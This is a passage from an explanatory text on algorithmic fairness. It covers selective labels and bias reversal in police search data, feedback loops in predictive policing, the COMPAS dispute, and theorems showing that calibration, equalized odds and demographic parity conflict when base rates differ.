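To prove it, let μ be the average of q among Black people with the same recorded features, and let u = q − μ be the part that comes from unrecorded information. Officers search when u is at least c − τ − μ, so the model learns

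prediction = μ + average of u among people with u ≥ c − τ − μ

Raising τ lowers the threshold for a search. Everyone this adds to the data has a lower u than the people officers were already searching, so the average u cannot rise. The formula for white people does not include τ.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Suppose that, in both groups, pedestrians with the same recorded features come in four equally common types, whose behaviour implies a 5%, 10%, 20% or 45% chance of carrying contraband. The average chance is then 20% in each group. The last three columns show what a model would learn from three training targets.

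| Officers search everyone with a chance of at least | Contraband found, among people searched | Officer searched, among everyone | Officer searched and found contraband, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.5% | 50% | 16.25% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% | 18.75% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

If officers use the 20% bar for white people and the 10% bar for Black people, a model trained on search results assigns a risk of 32.5% to white people and 25% to Black people. A program that searched everyone above 30% would search only the white people. Both predictions are too high because officers search the most suspicious people, but the error is smaller for Black people.

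Bias reversal therefore describes how predictions change as officers become more biased. It doesn't guarantee that the final predictions are accurate, fair or lower for Black people than for white people. A decision-maker who favours a group can also produce data that make the model less favourable to that group.

### Why the training target matters

Only the first target reverses the bias. A model trained to predict whether officers searched someone learns the officers' lower bar for searching Black people, and predicts a 75% chance of a search for Black people and 50% for white people. Employers choose a similar target when they train a hiring model on past hiring decisions.

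The third target keeps everyone in the data and labels people who were not searched as having no contraband. Because officers search Black people on less suspicion, they find more of the contraband Black people carry, while the same amount carried by white people goes unrecorded. The model reproduces this bias, predicting a contraband rate of 18.75% for Black people and 16.25% for white people. The officers' prejudice affects the labels under this target, whereas under the first it affects only who is in the data.

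Prejudice can also reduce the number of labels a group has, as when a manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones. The few Black applicants who get jobs then have unusually strong unrecorded qualities, and a model trained on employees' performance predicts that other Black applicants would perform as well. As the manager becomes more prejudiced, the model's predictions favour Black applicants more but become less accurate. In the search example, by contrast, greater prejudice made the predictions for Black people more accurate.

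An employer may still prefer a model that inherits the bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) considers a firm that screens applicants from a disadvantaged group using a prejudiced manager's records. The firm can train a model to predict who is qualified, using only the people the manager hired, or to predict whom the manager would have hired. The first model, which reverses the bias, is more profitable until the manager's prejudice reaches a single threshold, where the two are equally profitable. Above that threshold, the second model is more profitable. A likely reason is that a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of the group, so the first model overestimates the rest of the group.

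### A simulation with New York searches

Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York programme that let police stop and sometimes search people on the street. The data covered more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. The researchers used only the records for Black and non-Hispanic white people.

They split the searches into two parts. On the first, they trained a model to predict contraband from all the available information, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. This model stood in for an officer's judgement. They applied it to the second part and hid the results of searches where the predicted chance of contraband fell below a threshold chosen for each race. They always kept half the searches but varied the share that involved Black people from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained new models without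 the stated reasons.

As the simulated bias increased, fewer Black people ranked in the top half of predicted risk when the model learned from search results, but more did when it learned from search decisions or from results with missing values set to zero. All three trends match the theory.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works with realistic features and limited data, but not that New York's actual records reverse police bias. The police had actually searched everyone in the experiment, and the researchers added the additional bias. Keeping the total number of searches fixed also meant raising the threshold for searching white people while lowering it for Black people. This probably made the reversal stronger than in the theorem, where the threshold for white people stays the same.

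### When the model is blind

The theorem assumes that the model has each person's race as an input. If the other features reveal race perfectly, a model without that input reverses the bias just as strongly. Features that reveal group membership can therefore benefit a group here, even though they make biased labels more harmful to the mislabelled group.

The result can reverse if the features only partly reveal race. Suppose a city has 1,000 white residents, 900 of them in the North, and 1,000 Black residents, 900 of them in the South. In each area, officers have searched a tenth of each group and found contraband on 30% of the people they searched. A blind model that uses only the area scores everyone at 30%.

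Officers then become more biased and search another 20 Black people, of whom 10% have contraband. If all 20 are in the South, the score there falls to 26.7%. The average score becomes 27% for Black people and 29.7% for white people, so the bias reverses. If all 20 are in the North, the score falls there instead, and the averages swap. White people then benefit from the extra searches of Black people, because the model doesn't use race and gives everyone in the North the same lower score.

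Rambachan and Roth describe this possibility in general terms. The direction of a blind model's bias depends on whether the people searched only because of officers' bias have features more typical of their own group or of the other one. A developer who doesn't know who those people were can't assume that the model will reverse the officers' bias.

### What bias reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires officers to use unrecorded information. If they decided only from features and race, and the model had both, the search results would give the correct risk for every kind of person officers search. A lower threshold for searching would add new kinds of people to the data but wouldn't change the predictions for the others. The theorem still holds when officers make random errors in judgement, provided the errors are unrelated to guilt and to the unrecorded information, and follow a suitable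 distribution, such as a bell curve.

The effect also depends on the form of discrimination. A manager might have no prejudice but find it harder to judge one group's ability. As with the college's noisy test, a single high cut-off then selects more people from that group who did well by luck. A model trained on how the people selected later performed would learn to predict worse performance for that group, even for applicants with the same recorded features.

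The theorem also assumes that outcomes are recorded accurately. If officers plant evidence on Black people or ignore what they find on white people, the search results contain label bias. The same problem arises when a prejudiced manager both chooses employees and rates their performance. Bias reversal is therefore most plausible where someone other than the decision-maker records the outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

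### Untested patients

Medical datasets that label untested patients as healthy use the third training target. Chang and colleagues warn that undertesting can then perpetuate itself, because doctors who trust the trained model's scores will order even fewer tests for the undertested group.

In the earlier example, doctors tested 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, so equal rates of illness were recorded as 8% and 5%. Suppose each group has 100 patients, the hospital can run another 130 tests, and doctors choose patients at random within each group. If the hospital distributes the tests in proportion to the recorded rates, it will again test 80 and 50 patients, and the new results will appear to confirm the old ones. If it gives priority to the group with the higher recorded rate, it will test all of group 1 and 30 patients in group 2. The recorded rates will then be 10% and 3%, although the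 actual rates of illness have not changed.

Undertesting does little harm to the labels if doctors skip only healthy patients, so Chang and colleagues focus on cases where it leads to more missed diagnoses in one group. They also measure how well a model ranks patients from different groups against each other. A model can rank the patients within each group correctly and still place sick patients from the undertested group below healthy patients from the other. Such errors matter when both groups compete for the same tests or beds.

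Training only on tested patients avoids false negatives but brings back selection on unrecorded information. If doctors test women only when they look very ill, a high share of the women they test will be ill, and the model will overestimate the risk for other women with similar records. By the logic of bias reversal, this overestimate would direct more tests to women, whom doctors had neglected, although the scores would still be wrong.

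### Feedback loops in policing

Predictive policing programs use past crime data to decide where to send patrols, and they tend to treat unrecorded crime as crime that didn't happen. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates the incidents that officers discover on patrol from those that residents report. Officers can discover crime only where the program sends them, so the program's decisions affect its future data.

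The researchers model this with an urn containing red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the police patrol the area of that colour. If they discover a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls represents the program's estimate of where crime happens.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the program does not settle on an equal split of patrols. The long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely. With 609 balls for the first area and 379 for the second, the program would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first area.

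If the rates differ even slightly, the program eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to B. In the urn, however, B gains balls slightly faster, which attracts more patrols, which find more crime there and add still more balls.

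Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of drug policing. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, while a randomly chosen third had only 7. Estimates of daily drug crimes from health surveys were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. Patrols allocated in proportion to these estimates would go to the first area 56.7% of the time when it is paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the third. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, the share of patrols sent to the first area moved towards 100% in both pairings.

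Reports from residents limit the problem because they come in regardless of where the police patrol. If the program gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight, the first area's share of patrols under the researchers' formula is about 60% and 66%, only a few points too high. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere. The error could be larger if people in heavily patrolled areas report more, or if people who distrust the police report less.

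The researchers also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial program. Its allocation varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares, even with many reported incidents. They improved this with a simple change that discards a larger share of the incidents discovered in areas with more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the program discards 90% of the incidents they discover there. With this change, the allocations centred on the correct shares, again assuming that the incidents reflect true crime rates.

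PredPol uses only records of past incidents and has no information about race. But if areas differ in racial composition, a feedback loop that sends more patrols to some of them creates a disparity between racial groups. The extra patrols also lead to more arrests, which a court's risk tool may later use as both a feature and a label.

### Equal error rates that hold only in the data

Selection can mislead an auditor even when it leaves every score correct. Suppose the bank had lent to all 100 applicants in group 1 and to everyone in group 2 with a medium or long credit history, but to only 5 of group 2's 65 applicants with short histories, and that one of those 5 had repaid. The scores for short, medium and long histories would still be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, because people with the same history repay equally often in both groups.

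But group 2 would now have only 28 repayers in the data, and the classifier would approve 27 of them. Group 2's true positive rate would appear to be 96%, compared with 90% for group 1, but its rate among all applicants is 67.5%. An auditor would conclude that the classifier slightly favours creditworthy people in group 2, when it refuses almost a third of them.

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study what happens when a developer sets a separate classifier threshold for each group so that true positive rates are equal in the training data. Residual unfairness is the gap in true positive rates that remains among the people the classifier is used on. Because the rates are equal in the training data, this gap equals the difference between how much one group's rate changes from the data to that population and how much the other's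 does.

A classifier adjusted to approve repayers from each group at equal rates in the training data can still approve them at unequal rates among all applicants. "Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data" (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) attributes this to "disparate benefit of the doubt". If a bank has approved doubtful applicants from one group but only the safest from another, the second group's repayers in the data have unusually high scores. A strict threshold approves most of them, but it rejects many other applicants from that group who would have repaid and are missing from the data because the bank never approved them. The adjusted classifier therefore harms the group that the bank had already treated more harshly.

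In Kallus and Zhou's simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Past approvals depended on these two features and on group. Every classifier that equalized the groups' true positive rates in the training data, at a rate between 58% and 95%, disadvantaged that group in the full population. The scores were correct, so the harm came entirely from the thresholds.

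They then used New York's stop-and-frisk records to train a model that decides whom to search for weapons, with innocence as the positive outcome. They adjusted the model in two ways, once for equal opportunity and once for equalized odds. Each adjustment made the rates it targets equal for every group in the police data. Afterward, they estimated the adjusted models' errors for the city's whole population.

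| Group | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | Weapon carriers missed, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, in the police data | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, in the city | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, in the city | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, in the city | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic, in the city | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other, in the city | 16% | 17% | 18% |

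Under both adjustments, the model would target innocent white people less often than innocent people from every other group. Under equalized odds, it would also miss more of the white people who carry weapons.

The figures are uncertain because nobody has search results for people the police never stopped. To compensate, Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to stops from precincts and racial groups that the police data under-represent. This assumes that the people police stop are like the people they don't stop in the same precinct and racial group. That is doubtful, since officers are supposed to stop people who behave suspiciously. The results therefore give stronger support to the conclusion that where police make stops can undo a fairness adjustment than to the estimates of how many innocent people the model would target.

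These findings are compatible with bias reversal because they concern how the threshold is set, while bias reversal concerns the predictions. A lower bar for searching Black people brings more people with little sign of guilt into the data, which can lower the group's predicted risk. The lower bar also makes innocent Black people easier to recognize as innocent in the data than in the city. A developer who equalizes error rates in the data will therefore set too harsh a threshold for Black people, which may cancel out the benefit of the lower predictions.

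If the chance of entering the data depends only on group, a classifier's error rates within each group are the same in the data as in the population. For example, a bank that lent to a random half of group 2 could measure that group's true positive rate without bias, although the smaller sample would make the estimate less precise.

### What lenders can learn despite missing outcomes

If a bank evaluates its current lending rule only on people it accepted, everyone in its data who repaid also got a loan, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in every group. The measured gap in equal opportunity is therefore always zero, however unfair the rule is. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a rule can show no disparity among accepted people and still produce disparity overall.

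Many lenders fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. For the difference in repayment rates between two groups, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₂ε₂)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error in the predictions for those people. The bank refuses 30% of group 1 and 65% of group 2. If the predictions overstate repayment by 10 percentage points in both groups, they add 3 points to group 1's rate and 6.5 points to group 2's. A true gap of 20 points then looks like 16.5, so predictions that are equally wrong for both groups still hide part of the disparity.

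Their formula implies that if the measured gap and the distortion are each at most half of some limit, the true gap is within the limit. The lender can't observe the distortion, so the researchers estimate an upper bound for it from people whom earlier versions of the policy accepted. They built this approach into a learning algorithm for settings where each decision also affects people's future finances. The algorithm encourages approving some applicants the lender is unsure about, which makes the predictions more reliable. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair and successful as an algorithm given every outcome. The method assumes that the lender's decisions don't depend on unrecorded signs of who will repay.

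In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask what data can establish about the frontier between fairness and accuracy without that assumption. A rule is on the frontier if no alternative improves fairness or any group's accuracy without worsening another of these measures. The frontier matters for disparate impact in American employment law because a practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer just as well.

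When outcomes are missing, a rule's accuracy is unknown, but researchers can sometimes still prove that a better rule exists. Liu and colleagues do this by assuming that the current rule was right in every case where the outcome is missing. Suppose the current rule makes 30 known errors in each group and an alternative makes 10. The two rules disagree about 15 people in each group whose outcomes are missing. Even if the alternative is wrong about all 15, it makes only 25 errors in each group, so it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

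If the current rule is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are, then there is a single alternative that improves accuracy for both groups in every case, without widening the gap in approval rates. The alternative does not use group membership, so a blind classifier can achieve this improvement. If outcomes are missing at random among people with the same features and group, the data are enough to identify the whole frontier.

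The results for unrestricted selection apply only when outcomes are yes/no, accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness is measured by demographic parity. They also require the data to include both good and bad outcomes for almost every combination of features. A bank that has never lent to anyone with a short credit history does not meet this condition, and would have to lend to some of these applicants to find out who repays.

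## Which fairness criteria can hold together

Even when the data are complete and every label is correct, a classifier that makes mistakes can't satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups all at once if the groups have different base rates. Usually it can't satisfy even two of them. A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, brought this conflict to public attention.

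### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. It counts scores of 5 to 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk". A false positive is someone with a higher-risk score who does not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders with a low score, or one minus the true positive rate.

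| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. As the last row shows, a higher-risk score was followed by a new offence about equally often in both groups. Chouldechova confirms that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at the cut-offs people use and is roughly calibrated by race, but finds that its error rates differ between the groups across the whole range of cut-offs.

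Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the disparity grew when only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to get that label.

Both sides had calculated their figures correctly from the same data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error inflates the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates covers only people with the same outcome.

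### Why equal predictive values force unequal errors

Chouldechova shows that the figures in the table depend on one another. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier correctly flags N·p·(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, and wrongly flags N·(1 − p)·FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

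FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, and the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both. Of 100 people in the first group, 50 reoffend and the tool flags 30 of them. For 60% of its flags to be right, it must also flag 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 0.40. Of 100 people in the second group, it flags 18 of the 30 who reoffend and 12 of the 70 who don't, which is a false positive rate of about 0.17.

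The formula requires some imbalance in COMPAS's error rates, but not the imbalance that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had missed only 28% of white reoffenders, the same share as among Black reoffenders, and its predictive value for white defendants had stayed at 59%, their false positive rate would have been 32%. The gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates would have been 13 percentage points instead of 21. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could have built such a tool from the available information.

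The one exception among classifiers that make mistakes is a tool that has no false positives and misses the same share of reoffenders in every group. Its predictive value is 1 in every group, so it satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds. For example, a court would meet both criteria if it flagged a random half of the reoffenders and nobody else.

ProPublica's technical response tries to set base rates aside by comparing likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. In its own table, 63% of Black defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white ones, yet ProPublica concludes from the ratios that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend. The odds of reoffending after a higher-risk score equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the group's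 prior odds. Those prior odds were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones, which gives 1.70 and 1.45. Likelihood ratios don't resolve the conflict between fairness criteria, because when base rates differ, equal predictive values require unequal likelihood ratios.

Unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high-risk score a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the two groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were a year in jail, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white non-reoffenders.

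### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to yes/no decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar theorem for scores. Their three criteria are calibration within groups, balance for the positive class, and balance for the negative class. Balance for a class means that people with that outcome have the same average score in every group. The two balance conditions extend equal error rates from decisions to scores.

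Let y be the average score of a group's positives and x the average score of its negatives. Calibration fixes the average score of the whole group. At each score s, a share s of the people have the positive outcome, so adding up everyone's scores gives the number of positives, and the group's average score equals its base rate p. That average is also a weighted average of y and x, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

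Balance requires both groups to have the same y and x. Rearranging the equation gives (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y). If y is less than 1, dividing both sides by (1 − y)(1 − p) gives

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless y is 1, which makes x zero. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so in that case every positive scores exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

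The invented bank's scores, which are calibrated, illustrate the conflict. People who repay have an average score of 0.74 in group 1 and 0.605 in group 2. Those who default average 0.39 and 0.26. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows how large these gaps have to be:

p₁·(y₁ − y₂) + (1 − p₁)·(x₁ − x₂) = (p₁ − p₂) × [1 − (y₂ − x₂)]

The left side is a weighted average of the gap among repayers and the gap among defaulters. The right side is the difference in base rates times how far the score falls short of perfectly separating group 2's repayers from its defaulters. For the bank, the right side is 0.2 × 0.66, or 0.13. If a calibrated score separates group 2's repayers and defaulters no better than this one does, it can close one gap only by widening the other.

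The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement, even when people's groups are known. If the groups have equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions, though such a score doesn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

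### Conflicts between pairs of criteria

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) combines the pairwise conflicts in a single result. In the table, demographic parity means the groups have the same score distribution, and equalized odds means they have the same score distribution among people with the same outcome. Each base rate lies strictly between 0 and 1.

| Pair of criteria | When both can hold if base rates differ |
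|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only if the score carries no information about the outcome |
| Equalized odds and calibration within groups | Only if prediction is perfect |
| Demographic parity and calibration within groups | Never, even if prediction is perfect |

Calibration and demographic parity can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate and demographic parity makes the average scores equal across groups.

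For yes/no decisions, the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds follows from the share of a group that receives the positive decision, which is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their shares differ by

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds, two groups are selected at the same rate only if their base rates are equal or the classifier selects positives and negatives at the same rate, as a lottery does. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the young workers would.

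| Rule | Preselected: experienced, young | True positive rate: experienced, young | False positive rate: experienced, young |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| C | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |

Rule A satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds but does no better than random selection. Rule B satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Rule C satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it preselects a larger share of the young workers who would not repay.

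Predictive parity is also easier than calibration to combine with demographic parity. If the bank in the earlier example approved only a random half of the 70 people it accepts in group 1, it would approve 35% of each group. Its predictive value would still be 77% in both. But 33 of the 65 people it refused in group 1 would have repaid, compared with 13 of 65 in group 2. If refusals also had to be equally reliable in both groups, the criteria would conflict again.

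### How much the conflicts matter in practice

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few institutions need error rates to be identical. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models can satisfy criteria that seem incompatible if small differences are allowed. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that tests by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets often found milder trade-offs than the theorems suggest.

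Chouldechova's formula helps to explain why. If the base rates in the earlier example were 0.45 and 0.40 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, the false positive rates would be 0.33 and 0.27, and the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 6. Whether a 6-point gap is acceptable depends on the decision. It would hardly matter for advertising, but in criminal justice it could put thousands of people in jail.

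Smola and Smola calculate the smallest departure from demographic parity and equalized odds that a useful classifier must accept. Let ε be the gap in positive decisions and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ)/|p₁ − p₂|

COMPAS has a TPR − FPR of 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, and the groups' base rates differ by 0.12. The two gaps must therefore add up to at least 3.5 percentage points, but for COMPAS the total is 45. A tool that gave up predictive parity could come much closer to both criteria without becoming less informative, as measured by TPR − FPR. In tests on COMPAS and two income datasets, Smola and Smola found that exact equalized odds required less informative predictions only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

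Their main theorem concerns audits that use a finite list of criteria. Many criteria compare the average of some function between two groups, such as the share of people above a threshold. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another one, even when base rates are equal. For example, a bank could approve equal shares of both groups at a threshold of 0.5 but very unequal shares at 0.8.

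This is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness. But under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, including ones nobody would object to. An auditor concerned with a limited set of harms can still test for all of them. In the COMPAS data, the two most informative criteria left a difference too small to measure.

Satisfying a criterion can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Benger and Ligett (*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, 2026) study sufficiency, which for yes/no decisions requires positive predictions to be right equally often in every group, and negative predictions likewise. A single threshold on calibrated scores usually violates sufficiency. Benger and Ligett find the most accurate rule that satisfies it, which uses each person's group and, where necessary, makes some decisions at random.

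On data about FICO credit scores, the rule lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%.

| | Before: white, Black | After: both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers who repay | 91%, 79% | 91% |
| Refused borrowers who would have repaid | 20%, 13% | 23% |

The share of people approved for loans equals (p − FOR)/(PPV − FOR), where FOR is the share of refused people who would have repaid. Whatever the base rates were, the figures imply that approvals fell by about 15 percentage points or more for Black borrowers and by at most about 4 points for white borrowers. The lender made its approvals equally reliable by refusing many Black borrowers it would otherwise have accepted. For white borrowers, no threshold could produce the required rates, so the lender decided some of their applications at random instead of by score.

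The loss of accuracy can be much smaller. In census data on income, with sex as the protected attribute, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. Benger and Ligett warn that exact sufficiency becomes harder to achieve as the number of groups grows.

Weakening one of the criteria can also avoid the conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and the condition is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. However, under Spanning, a score of 0.7 need not mean that 70% of the people who receive it have the predicted outcome.

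### The case for equal error rates

ProPublica argued that a judge wants to know how often people with a high COMPAS score reoffend, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care how often the tool wrongly marks such people as dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the defendant's complaint in similar terms, saying that people in the negative class of one group get higher scores although they have done nothing to warrant them.

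In a related argument, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman says that predictive parity concerns what to believe about people, while fairness also concerns how to treat them, which means deciding how many false positives to accept to avoid a false negative. With COMPAS, there were 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, compared with 0.76 among white defendants. In Hellman's view, such a difference suggests unfairness but does not prove it.

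The main objection to requiring equal error rates across groups is that these rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, even if the decision-maker treats everyone alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. A discriminatory threshold affects people near it, but error rates also include people far from it, who would get the same decision under any reasonable threshold.

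*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that a police force could therefore lower the false positive rate by arresting more innocent people. In Broward County, COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 45%. If the police had arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS had given them all low scores, the rate would have dropped to 29%. The tool would have looked fairer without any benefit to the 805, and the extra arrests would have done considerable harm to the people arrested.

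Equalizing error rates also requires treating people with the same risk differently. To give repayers in group 2 the same 90% chance of a loan as those in group 1, the bank would have to approve 45 of group 2's 65 applicants with short credit histories. Nine of them would repay and 36 would default, and the defaults could damage the borrowers' finances as well as the bank's. The announcement of a talk in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* describes Goel's alternative, which is to treat people of similar risk similarly.

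These objections show that an error-rate gap doesn't prove a threshold is discriminatory, but the gap still matters because non-reoffenders in one group are wrongly detained more often than those in the other. A court could respond by collecting better information or making the consequences of a high score less severe.

### The case for calibration and its critics

Kleinberg and colleagues' main argument for calibration is that if a score of 0.6 means a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Altering the scores to equalize error rates would create that incentive.

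The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that calibration is the only common statistical criterion that fairness might require. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes his example, in which each person receives a coin and an algorithm predicts whether it will land heads. In a version with simplified numbers, each coin has its true chance of heads printed on it, and the algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half.

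| Room | Coins | Heads | Wrong predictions of heads | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 with a 90% chance, 10 with a 10% chance | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, and the algorithm uses the best possible information about each coin without considering the room. Yet its false positive rate is four times as high in room 2, where its predictions of heads are right 60% of the time, compared with 90% in room 1. Hedden concludes that violating these criteria cannot by itself make an algorithm unfair, since nobody has wronged the people in room 2.

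According to the institute's summary, "People Are Not Coins" accepts that the criteria are not necessary for fairness in every system, but argues that Hedden's example doesn't apply to most automated decisions today and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them. One important difference is that the coin algorithm uses each person's own chance, while the bank's score of 0.6 is an average over everyone with a medium credit history, including people whose income or savings would show them to be safe borrowers. If the bank collects less useful information about one group, members of that group can reasonably complain about the resulting errors, even if the score is calibrated.

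Others doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be judged differently.

Calibration within one group also doesn't guarantee calibration within the other groups a person belongs to. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, but it overstates women's risk of reoffending, so a Black woman with a high score may be less likely to reoffend than the score suggests. Calibration within every possible group would require perfect prediction, since the people who will reoffend and the people who won't are groups too.

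Hedden's example gives a better reason to reject equal error rates as a requirement for every fair algorithm than to defend any particular calibrated tool. COMPAS could be calibrated by race and still be unfair because it ignores relevant facts about defendants, or because courts respond too harshly to its scores.

Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several conflicting metrics, because each represents a view of fairness that some people hold, and dropping one would leave out their concerns. This is sensible advice for an audit, which can report all the metrics. But the bank can adopt only one lending rule at a time. If it wants equal opportunity, it has to decide how many more defaults it will accept, and if it keeps a single threshold, it has to justify refusing almost a third of group 2's creditworthy applicants.

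## How biased data changes which criteria are met

An auditor can check most fairness criteria against either the recorded label or the true outcome, and a classifier can pass one check and fail the other. Usually the auditor has only the recorded label. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that popular criteria such as calibration and equal false positive rates implicitly depend on the labels being true, and that papers on these criteria often acknowledge label bias but rarely measure it.

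### A fair classifier that looks unfair

To test its classifier, a lender gives loans to 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Half of each group repays. In both groups, the classifier would have approved 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters. But the lender's files wrongly list a random 30% of group 2's repaid loans as defaults.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, true outcomes | Group 2, recorded labels |
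|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| Refused and repaid | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Approved and defaulted | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| Refused and defaulted | 400 | 400 | 430 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
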